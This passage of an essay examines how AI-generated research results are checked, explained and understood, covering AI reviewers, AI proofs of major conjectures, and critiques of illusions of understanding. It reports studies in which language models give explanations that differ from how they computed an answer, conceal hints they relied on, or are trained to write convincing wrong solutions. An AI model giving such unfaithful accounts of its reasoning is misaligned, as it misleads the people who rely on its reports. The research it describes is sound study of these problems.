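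AI review is also cheap. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could use refine.ink, one of the tools Litvak tested, at about $60 a review. At that price, reviewing the 1,000 results in the earlier calculation would cost $60,000, far less than paying an expert to spend 40 hours on each.

But nobody has shown how often these reviewers raise false alarms. Litvak did not measure this, and a reviewer that objected to everything would catch every planted error. The same uncertainty applies to the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Their agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the points that the human experts later made, but it never accepted a draft. Both papers were bad, so the study does not show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. The reviewer also listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

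Different AI judges can also reach very different verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company re-grade 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. Human experts are also imperfect judges. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a study in which researchers hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists had to verify, and calls expert verification unreliable.

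Using several reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors. A second who independently catches 80 per cent of the rest leaves four. If the second has the same blind spots as the first, all 20 remain, although both reviewers have approved every result. Jeannot expects this to happen when the same underlying model produces a result and checks it, and he calls such a check "an echo". Litvak's results are more encouraging, because the systems' misses overlapped only partly. But his test included no errors made by an AI author, so it cannot show whether a model tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

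Automated replication has the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents can reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago, which should make it easier to find coding errors and missing data. But rerunning an analysis on the same data cannot reveal that the data were unsuitable.

In data from people with Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos found that a group of proteins declined faster after a certain point in the build-up of tau, a protein linked to the disease. The Kosmos team gave this claim, including the exact breakpoint, to its data-analysis agent and asked it to test the claim on the same data. All five runs supported it. This helps guard against a chance coding error, but Kosmos uses the same agent, so the runs could share a bad assumption with the original analysis. The team also found a similar decline in an independent dataset of gene activity when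 comparing neurons with and without tau tangles. That is stronger evidence for the decline, but a comparison of two groups cannot confirm where the breakpoint lies.

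## Turning a checked result into an understood one

Once a result has passed its checks, people still have to work out why it holds. Mathematicians have the most practice at doing this for AI-generated results. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao calls this work proof digestion and treats it as the third part of solving a problem, after generating a proof and verifying it. Someone who has digested a proof understands its main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how a person might have come up with the proof, and which new questions it makes answerable.

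For example, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, their product is too, because (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Multiplying out either side gives a²c² + a²d² + b²c² + b²d². This proves the identity but doesn't show how someone could find the right-hand side without guessing.

To digest the proof, a mathematician looks for the key idea, which is that a² + b² is the square of the distance from the origin to the point (a, b). This point is naturally treated as the complex number a + bi. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their distances from the origin, and the product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. The formula is therefore a known fact about complex numbers, and nobody needs the long expansion any more. It also generates new sums of squares. From 5 = 1² + 2² and 13 = 2² + 3² it gives 65 = 4² + 7², and writing 13 as 3² + 2² gives 65 = 1² + 8².

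Research proofs go through the same steps much more slowly. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages: mathematicians find a proof, verify it, write it up clearly, digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory of the field. By the last stage, a theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and notes that AI models learned their mathematics from its products.

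AI systems have sped up the first two stages, but Tao says digestion "has not budged". By May 2026, a website that collects Erdős's problems had about 20 AI-assisted solutions waiting for someone to assess them, up from one or two. Many came from people who said they had no time to check the proofs themselves.

The way AI systems write makes their proofs harder to digest. Tao describes a correct ten-page proof of an Erdős problem in which a key lemma is Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. The name never appears in the proof, so a reader could easily mistake a routine ingredient for the main discovery. Too much polish can also mislead readers. Human authors tend to leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down.

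### How long it has taken

On 20 May, the day OpenAI announced the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a "short, digested, human-verified version" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The nine mathematicians needed only about four pages for the proof and an overview. They could prepare it before the announcement because OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

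The main idea extends the square grids that Erdős knew about. A grid point is a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. If the grid is shrunk to a spacing of one-fifth, each point has extra neighbours at distance one, because 5 factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i) and (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 is a step of length one. A spacing of 1/65 also uses the factors of 13, which raises the number of neighbours at distance one from 12 to 36 for points away from the edge. Using more primes increases the number further, but too slowly to refute the conjecture.

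In outline, the counterexample replaces these complex numbers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems and projects their points onto the plane. In the d-th system, the number of points grows roughly like A^d and the number of steps of length one roughly like B^d, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. Since B^d = (A^d)^δ with δ = log B/log A, the number of steps is roughly a fixed power of the number of points. The hard part is finding infinitely many systems for which A can stay fixed. Alon and colleagues traced the results needed for the argument to existing work by several groups of number theorists, including a theory that Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s.

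The nine mathematicians therefore recovered the key idea and its connection to known mathematics, and they had a better proof than the one they started with. In a passage from their paper quoted in *An OpenAI model has disproven a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, they write that the AI's proof was completely valid but that people at OpenAI and elsewhere "significantly improved" it.

Tao needed only a day to make progress with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is a non-zero constant, other polynomials can undo the map. Alpöge announced his three-variable counterexample on 20 July, and formal checks appeared the same day (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

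The example was easy to check, but nobody could see where it had come from. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports how Tao measured how surprising it was. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360 coefficients to adjust. Its Jacobian determinant has degree up to 18 and therefore up to 1,330 coefficients, all of which must equal zero except the constant. This gives up to 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, so a blind search was very unlikely to find a solution.

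Tao's post, which TagTeam dates to 21 July, rebuilds the example by multiplying polynomials of low degree, so that far fewer cancellations look like miracles. One cancellation still lacked a satisfactory geometric explanation. Tao disclosed that he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm calculations. The mathematician Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, says that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many written with AI help. These papers are a good sign that other people could use the method, although some may themselves need explaining.

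The Navier–Stokes proof took longer. Since OpenAI's version allows an outside force, an author can choose the flow first and then define the force as whatever makes the equation balance. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth and finite while the speed becomes infinite. Suppose the quantity u in the earlier blow-up example grows at the rate u² + f instead of u², where f is the force. The earlier solution, u = 1/(1 − t), has f = 0. If u = 2/(1 − t), it grows at the rate 2/(1 − t)², but u² is 4/(1 − t)², so f has to be −2/(1 − t)², which becomes infinite too. Only very special flows avoid this, and a reader of the proof wants to know why OpenAI's flow does.

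The 166-page paper did not make that easy to find. Buckmaster told NPR that his own rushed paper with Alpöge on related equations at least had "all the key ideas" in the introduction. Readers of OpenAI's paper lacked that help. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians had been trying to follow the proof since its release, and many of those who met at the Royal Society on 29 October criticised the laboratories for flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers. After about seven weeks, the mathematician Scott Armstrong reportedly judged that experts largely grasped the strategy, which would be quick for a problem of this importance. But the strategy is only the first step, and specialists may have to digest both the paper and the Lean code because they contain different proofs.

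The Riemann proof is the hardest case, because Alpöge released only code. Mathematicians had worked from Lean proofs before. In January 2026 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Erdős's problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Boris Alexeev ran the system again the same day to simplify the proof, and that the simpler version became the basis for an account in ordinary mathematical prose. Such an explanation need not follow the machine's proof. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) presents a theorem that another system, AxiomProver, proved by itself in Lean, but the machine's proofs do not resemble the readable argument in the paper. Mathematicians can therefore understand a theorem through one proof while relying on a different one for its formal check.

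Alpöge's code was far larger than either of these, and only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds tools, including whole areas of established mathematics that Lean's library did not yet have. The volunteers then had a program delete everything the final theorem does not use. This removed at most about 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

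Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic did much better by changing the proof itself. Sernau said that he and Claude replaced each definition with its full contents, which turned the nested files into one long argument. They looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, then divided the argument up again. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which let them drop the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

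The compact version has about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it on 26 November and found no errors, and that Andrew Sutherland's separate checks also went well. According to ITHome, the build time fell from 21 hours on a powerful machine to one or two on an ordinary one. But this version was written to save lines. People who want to follow the reasoning can use the version of about 300,000 lines, which comes with documentation and a guide.

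Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, and people gave direction and advice. When Sernau released them, no mathematician had read the proof through. Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI tools to write an account of the ideas. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages, but several intermediate results still had no readable proof. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses much of the Langlands programme, a vast set of theorems and conjectures that link number theory to the study of symmetry and that few people know well in full.

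In all four cases, how easy a proof was to check did not reliably show how much work it would take to explain. A few lines of calculation confirm the Jacobian counterexample, but one part of it remained mysterious. The unit distance and Jacobian results were short enough for one expert to hold in mind, which helped. The unit distance result was also unusual because people who knew the relevant mathematics worked on explaining it before it was announced.

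Tao also worries that an ugly first proof can discourage others from producing a good one, because mathematicians get credit for being first. Something similar happened with the shortening of the Riemann code. One person, using a $100 subscription to an OpenAI model, had rebuilt about 70 per cent of the proof in 35,000 lines when Anthropic's version appeared, and complained online that the company had finished first. If that project stops, mathematicians may lose a different and perhaps clearer route to the theorem.

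### Asking the AI for its reasons

An obvious shortcut is to have the model that found a result explain it, but the explanation may not match how the model arrived at the result. This often doesn't matter for a theorem, because a mathematician can check the mathematics in the explanation, but it can matter a great deal for a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a drug will work, and its explanation attributes the prediction to the drug's effect on a certain enzyme. A doctor might then trust the prediction for patients who have the enzyme and ignore it for those who don't. If the prediction was based on something else, both decisions could be wrong.

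Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a mismatch when they traced the internal computations of a small Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which explains why the answer is 95 but isn't how the model got it.

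Models can also leave out reasons they should disclose. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was about 39 per cent. Newer models may disclose more, but these results are a reason to treat the summaries of reasoning that OpenAI published with its October papers as clues to how the model worked, not as a reliable record. The lack of a reliable record makes the papers harder to digest, because Tao thinks that authors help their readers by describing false starts as well as successes.

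Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school-level mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and a larger model to write solutions for it. They rewarded the larger model sometimes for convincing the judge with correct solutions and sometimes for convincing it with wrong ones, so the judge had to learn to spot tricks. People working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions the larger model wrote when it was rewarded for correct, convincing ones. When the researchers rewarded correct answers alone, the model's solutions became harder for people to check. However, the model that wrote the more checkable solutions got fewer problems right.

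That experiment used problems with known answers, and a proof can be easy to check without explaining anything, like the six-case proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6. Tao doubts that developers can train models to digest proofs, because nobody has a good measure of digestion to reward. A model could learn to cite the right papers and highlight an idea in every section, and still emphasise the wrong things. Sometimes the importance of an idea only becomes clear years later. His argument is a reason not to rely on an automatic score, but it does not show that models are useless as assistants, and Tao used one himself for the Jacobian example.

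Another approach is to have the system produce a general program instead of a single solution, as Krenn's group did for quantum experiments. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes a system, FunSearch, that does this for the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction without any three lying on a line. FunSearch wrote short programs that build such sets, or smaller pieces from which mathematicians can assemble them. When the researchers read one successful program, they noticed that it treated the coordinates in groups of three with a particular symmetry. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and found better ones. Reading the program gave them a reusable idea, although the symmetry alone does not explain why the sets are so large.

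### Can the AI teach it?

Mario Krenn, the physicist behind the detector designs, has also proposed a test for whether an AI system has understood a scientific theory (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*). A teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains the theory and its typical consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations across a range of new situations, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

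The new situations are the important part of the test, because a textbook can contain a good explanation but not the answers to questions its author did not foresee. Krenn and colleagues draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its qualitative consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands why gases exert pressure can predict that a sealed can will burst in a fire without calculating the temperature at which it will burst.

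Passing the test would be good evidence that the AI understands the theory, provided that the referee avoids questions whose answers the AI could have memorised. Failing would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the AI might grasp something too complicated for any student to learn, or might be a bad teacher. For scientists, though, what the test shows about the student may be more useful than what it shows about the AI, because a student who can answer the referee's questions understands the theory whether or not the AI does. The test also guards against explanations that merely feel convincing, because the referee judges students by their answers rather than by whether they feel they understand.

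Tao would apply much the same standard to human authors. He thinks they should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it and credit earlier work properly. He regards a proof as incomplete until somebody can explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

### Rules for results that nobody understands yet

Heidari and Mohseni would let such results into the scientific record, with conditions. They propose four rules:

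- **Labelling.** A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
- **Priority.** Researchers first explain findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what science should pursue.

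For example, mathematicians whose theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis can now drop that assumption, but under the dependence rule they would add that the proof is not yet understood. Explaining the proof would also rank high under the priority rule because so much depends on it, even though the formal checks leave little chance that it is wrong.

Labelling is hard because understanding comes in degrees. Tao could explain most of the Jacobian counterexample, and a yes-or-no label would hide the part that still needs work. A short statement of what remains unexplained would be more useful. Heidari and Mohseni prefer labels to rules about how researchers may use AI because others can test the labels. A colleague can ask an author who claims to understand a result to explain it, but nobody can see whether the author consulted a chatbot before forming an opinion.

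They also allow an exception for emergencies, when a faster result might save many lives. Researchers could then leave the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI, but only if the stakes are exceptional and the people affected, or their representatives, decide democratically. The researchers would have to disclose what they had done, and explaining the results would take priority afterwards.

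Tao's rule is stricter. If it applied to every public release, it would have held back the Riemann code and the work of explaining it. The rule makes more sense for journals, because authors who cannot explain their own paper leave that job to referees, who have little time.

Mathematicians have begun to agree on norms. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, to mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and to policymakers. Tao quotes several of those for individual mathematicians, who should disclose the tools and computing resources they used, make papers easier to review by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs, and try to find and credit the sources of an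 AI's ideas. Credit and responsibility should stay with people. Most of these recommendations concern honesty and fairness, and an author could follow them all and still publish a proof that nobody can explain. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give more credit for exposition and refereeing, and less for being first.

These norms don't bind the companies that produce many of the results, and the 25 Fields medallists who issued September's statement could only appeal to those companies. Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes episode could have been a "wonderful proof-of-concept" for collaboration between people and AI. Another signatory, Martin Hairer, now sits on OpenAI's mathematics advisory group, which helps review results and may improve papers by doing so. But the group has no say in the pace of OpenAI's research, which largely determines how many proofs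 are waiting to be explained. It also has little power over releases, since the physicists' committee did not follow its advice on the Yang–Mills proof.

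## The illusions of understanding critique

A rule that scientists should label results they cannot explain works only if they can tell whether they understand a result. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argued that AI tools would make this harder because scientists who rely on them may believe they understand more about the world than they do. They warned that if enough scientists come to depend on the same tools, science may "produce more but understand less".

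Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist at Yale University and M. J. Crockett is a cognitive scientist at Princeton. In *Doing more but learning less* (Cummings, 2024), a Yale press release, Messeri says they object to the assumption that every use of AI will benefit science, but do not want scientists to stop using it.

### Four roles for AI

Messeri and Crockett began by reviewing recent publications from many disciplines about how AI could improve research. They sorted the hopes scientists expressed into four roles for AI.

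An Oracle helps design studies by summarising a literature too large for anyone to read and by proposing hypotheses. Examples include programs that predict protein structures, such as AlphaFold. A Surrogate supplies data that would be slow or expensive to collect. For instance, a language model might answer a psychologist's questions in place of human volunteers. One proposal cites as an advantage that such stand-ins can answer hundreds of questions "without fatigue". A Quant analyses data that are too large or complex for people, for example by labelling cell types. An Arbiter judges finished work, perhaps by screening manuscripts for a journal or predicting which published findings other researchers could replicate.

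Using AI in one role creates demand for it in the others. Surrogates produce more data than people can analyse, so laboratories need Quants. The extra papers that result need Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to summarise them.

Messeri and Crockett think scientists trust AI because, in every role, it promises to make them more productive and more objective. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, required careful thought or came with a heavy workload, all of which are true of research. People also trust AI more outside their own field, where they are least able to notice that a result is too good to be true.

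### Overrating one's own understanding

The psychology behind the argument goes back to experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the way 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

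Participants re-rated their original understanding as they went along. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings dropped sharply and that many people were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from general overconfidence, because people were much better at judging how well they knew facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in studies with a total of 607 participants.

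Keil suggested several causes of this illusion. Someone looking at a machine can see how its parts connect, and may mistake what they see for something they already know. A driver who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that they also understand the brake lines and pads. Explanations have no obvious end point, which makes it hard for people to test their own understanding. People also rarely have to give explanations, so they seldom find out that they can't.

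*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. A biologist who uses AlphaFold every day could similarly confuse knowing how to use it with understanding how proteins fold.

People also mistake others' knowledge for their own. Messeri and Crockett describe an experiment in which participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for it. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew without it, and students overestimated their knowledge after answering test questions with an AI's help.

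Rozenblit and Keil studied ordinary people, but Ylikoski gave reasons to expect the illusion in scientists too. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which are often left vague. Researchers at the frontier can't compare their answers with an expert's. They also depend on colleagues in other fields, whose understanding they aren't competent to judge. Ylikoski offered these as hypotheses. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites later research that found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

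### Three illusions and a monoculture

Messeri and Crockett apply this psychology to AI and describe three illusions. Their example of the illusion of explanatory depth is a scientist who uses a Quant to predict some phenomenon, sees that its predictions are 97 per cent accurate, and concludes that they understand the phenomenon. But the most accurate model may have little to do with the process that produced the data.

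The illusion of exploratory breadth affects whole fields. Scientists who have it think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. It arises because researchers prefer methods that are cheap, quick or prestigious, and those methods determine which questions they ask. For example, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easier to put on a website. Crockett told Cummings that Surrogates could do something similar. If a model seems to imitate survey answers well, researchers may run fewer experiments that need people to meet face to face. The number of new findings could keep rising without anyone noticing that those experiments were missing.

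Scientists under the illusion of objectivity believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Suppose a researcher replaces a survey of old people with answers from a language model trained mostly on text by younger people. If a real survey had too few old respondents, its records would show the shortage, but the model can produce as many "old" respondents as the researcher asks for. Messeri and Crockett compare this with the time when most scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared viewpoint for a neutral one. The mistake became visible only when people from other backgrounds joined them.

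The last two illusions accompany what Messeri and Crockett call scientific monocultures, in which one approach crowds out the alternatives. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but risks losing everything to one disease. A monoculture of knowing has too few kinds of questions and methods, and a monoculture of knowers has too few viewpoints.

A monoculture can develop without anyone being careless. The team that builds a tool makes dozens or hundreds of decisions about what data to train it on and what to measure. If the tool leads to prominent papers, teams that can't afford to build their own will adopt it, along with decisions they can't see. An error in the tool then affects many results, and fewer people are using a different method that might expose it. Messeri and Crockett stress that even competent users add to the problem, because their higher output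 helps AI-based research spread.

Their argument therefore combines a psychological claim, that scientists will misjudge what they know, with a social one, that research will become less varied. Either could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### An old problem with statistics

Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the illusion of explanatory depth is not unique to AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) goes much further, arguing that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a model that predicts well makes this worse. In the 1690s, for example, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but his verbal explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

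Most of their examples involve simple statistics. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz compared the average number of children in French-speaking and English-speaking families in Canada in the 1970s:

| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

Someone who knows only the national averages can correctly predict that English-speaking families tend to be larger. They might then look for something about English-speaking households that leads to more children. But French-speaking families were larger both in Quebec and outside it. Their national average was lower because families in Quebec were smaller, and 85.3 per cent of French-speaking families lived there, compared with 6.1 per cent of English-speaking ones.

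People can make this mistake without AI, so the objection that science has always carried the risk is correct. But errors are harder to find with AI. Splitting the data by province reveals this one, whereas nobody can check a large neural network's reasoning in this way. Shiffrin and colleagues say that it is essentially impossible to understand the basis of a large language model's output. They also expect illusions of understanding to increase as people get information more easily from outside sources. Their history shows that the problem is old, but it is also a reason to take Messeri and Crockett's warning seriously.

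Avoiding complicated models would not prevent illusions of understanding either. *The Flatland Fallacy* (Jolly and Chang, 2019) argues that psychologists get a false feeling of understanding from theories that are too simple. A complex model that predicts better than such a theory could show them they had missed something.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether incomplete understanding should count as an illusion. Every explanation is incomplete, and he argues that scientists who try to prove their own theories wrong remain aware of this. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. Like Rozenblit and Keil's request for a written explanation, these methods make people commit to something that can turn out to be wrong.

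### Felt and tested understanding

To detect an illusion of understanding, researchers have to measure both how well people think they understand something and how well they actually understand it. Michael Chromik and colleagues did this in 2021 with people who had read explanations of an AI system's behaviour. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the readers felt that they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. This supports the claim about explanatory depth quite directly, although the readers misunderstood an AI system rather than something in nature.

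Two experiments from late 2026 measured how explanations written by language models affect how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions and rated their understanding higher when the chart came with a written explanation. The average increase was 0.469 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 68 per cent of people would have felt they understood more.

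The effect was larger in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which concerns a system for spotting fake reviews. Participants judged whether explanations in ordinary language were more understandable than a display that only highlighted words in the review. Their preference for ordinary language was 1.29 standard deviations above neutral. On the same assumption, about 90 per cent of people would have preferred it.

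The experiments support one step in the argument, that AI-written explanations are good at making people feel that they understand more. Neither figure supports the later step, that this feeling is an illusion, because a good explanation should produce it too. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* also found that the increase in felt understanding statistically accounted for part of an increase in trust. This fits Messeri and Crockett's account, but the researchers did not vary felt understanding separately from the explanations, so something else about the explanations could have raised both.

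*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes an experiment that measures both perceived and actual understanding. Participants discuss a topic, such as the rules of the board game Quarto, with a language model. They rate their own understanding before and after the conversation, then take a test of whether they understand the topic and can apply what they know. The test comes only at the end because an earlier one might teach them something. The results can show whether the most confident participants also score best, but not how much anyone learned from the conversation, since some may have known the answers already. A comparison group that read an ordinary textbook explanation would help estimate how much they learned.

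These experiments involved everyday users and fairly simple topics. A closer test of the critique would have scientists rate their understanding of an AI-generated finding in their own field and then answer questions about cases the AI had not discussed. Researchers could adapt Krenn's proposed test, in which a referee questions a student about new situations.

### Do AI users study fewer topics?

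Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on the social claim in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, and later extended their data to 2025. They examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, going back to 1980. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Compared with experts' judgements, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and both missed papers and false alarms lower the score.

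Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to become research leaders, compared with 8.70 for the others.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar subjects are close together. The researchers then measured the diameter of the region covered by batches of AI papers and by batches of other papers from the same discipline. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

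Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI needs data. Topics with plenty of data attracted a disproportionate share of AI research, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. They compare this to searching under a lamp post, and worry that scientists will neglect questions where data are necessarily scarce, such as how natural phenomena began.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call this "lonely crowds", in which many people respond to the same popular paper without engaging with one another. However, the papers that cited an AI paper covered a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper. An individual AI paper therefore doesn't seem to narrow the research that follows it, and the narrowing comes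 from AI papers clustering around the same topics.

The abstract's claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study is stronger than the measurement supports. The 4.63 per cent is a difference between two groups of papers. Adding AI papers to the rest of science does not remove any topics, and they make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Science would become narrower overall only if AI drew researchers away from other subjects. The career advantages make that plausible, but the study does not show that it has happened.

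It is also unclear how far AI caused those advantages, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Hao and colleagues still found the advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

The study gives moderate support to Messeri and Crockett's claim about a monoculture of knowing and to their prediction that scientists will produce more. It doesn't measure whether scientists understand less. It also can't detect an illusion of exploratory breadth, because nobody asked the scientists how broad they thought their field was, and it doesn't examine whose viewpoints AI research represents.

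Most of the AI in these papers also predates the tools people now argue about. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for analysing images. Preliminary results for the years since 2023 look similar, but the comparison is getting harder. A scientist who uses a chatbot to write code or plan an experiment may not mention it in the abstract, so the study would count the paper as non-AI.

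### From tools to research agents

Messeri and Crockett submitted their article in July 2023, when no AI system could carry out most of a research project. They discuss predictive tools and text-generating models such as GPT-4, and they mention plans for AI scientists, but in the four roles they describe for AI, a person still connects the stages of the work. They expected the risks to persist as AI improves because, in their view, the illusions come from how people decide whom to trust. On this account, reducing AI errors will not remove the illusions, and more humanlike systems may make them worse.

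The proofs of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Alpöge and the physicists on the Yang–Mills committee admitted that they did not fully understand the proofs they were releasing. Mathematicians may be less prone to the illusion than researchers in other fields, though, because they expect to explain proofs to one another, and trying to explain something dispelled the illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments.

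The risk is probably greater when an AI scientist supplies a readable explanation along with its result. Kosmos, for example, interprets its findings in its reports, and when scientists checked them, these interpretations held up much less well than the other statements. Readers may not notice that something is missing from a fluent report, as they would with an impenetrable proof.

The two AI judges that reached such different verdicts on the same machine-written papers cannot both have been neutral Arbiters. But the illusion of objectivity depends on whether scientists believe that such judges are neutral.

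The most hopeful reply to the critique is that better AI will widen the search. AI has already done so in some cases, as with Urania's unfamiliar detector layouts and the wide range of problems in OpenAI's October papers.

But Urania could find only designs that its template and simulator allowed, and OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already stated. A system can search within such limits far more thoroughly than people could and still leave everything outside them unexplored. Scientists who see only the new results could easily overlook this. Messeri and Crockett call this mistake an illusion of exploratory breadth. Hao and colleagues think AI would do more to open new fields if it helped scientists make new kinds of observation instead of mainly analysing existing data.

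## How researchers lose the ability to understand

A scientist who overestimates their understanding may have colleagues who can correct them. Over a generation, heavy use of AI could leave fewer such colleagues, because people learn to judge research mainly by doing it.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that a community's understanding lasts only if each new generation of researchers acquires it. They cite the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described science as a tradition that includes skills nobody can fully write down. Philosophers call such skills tacit knowledge. For example, biologists may notice that a sample looks wrong before they can say why, usually after preparing many samples alongside someone more experienced.

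The loss would start with routine work. A research group gives AI agents the jobs that used to train new students, such as cleaning data, fixing code and summarising papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that early-career researchers learn to code by debugging, and learn to interpret statistical output by struggling with it. At first the group just gets its results sooner, because its senior members learned by doing these jobs and can still recognise a bad analysis. When they retire, their successors have supervised many analyses but carried out few, and may need another AI system to check whether an analysis is sound. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns that peer review could then come to depend on AI-written reviews.

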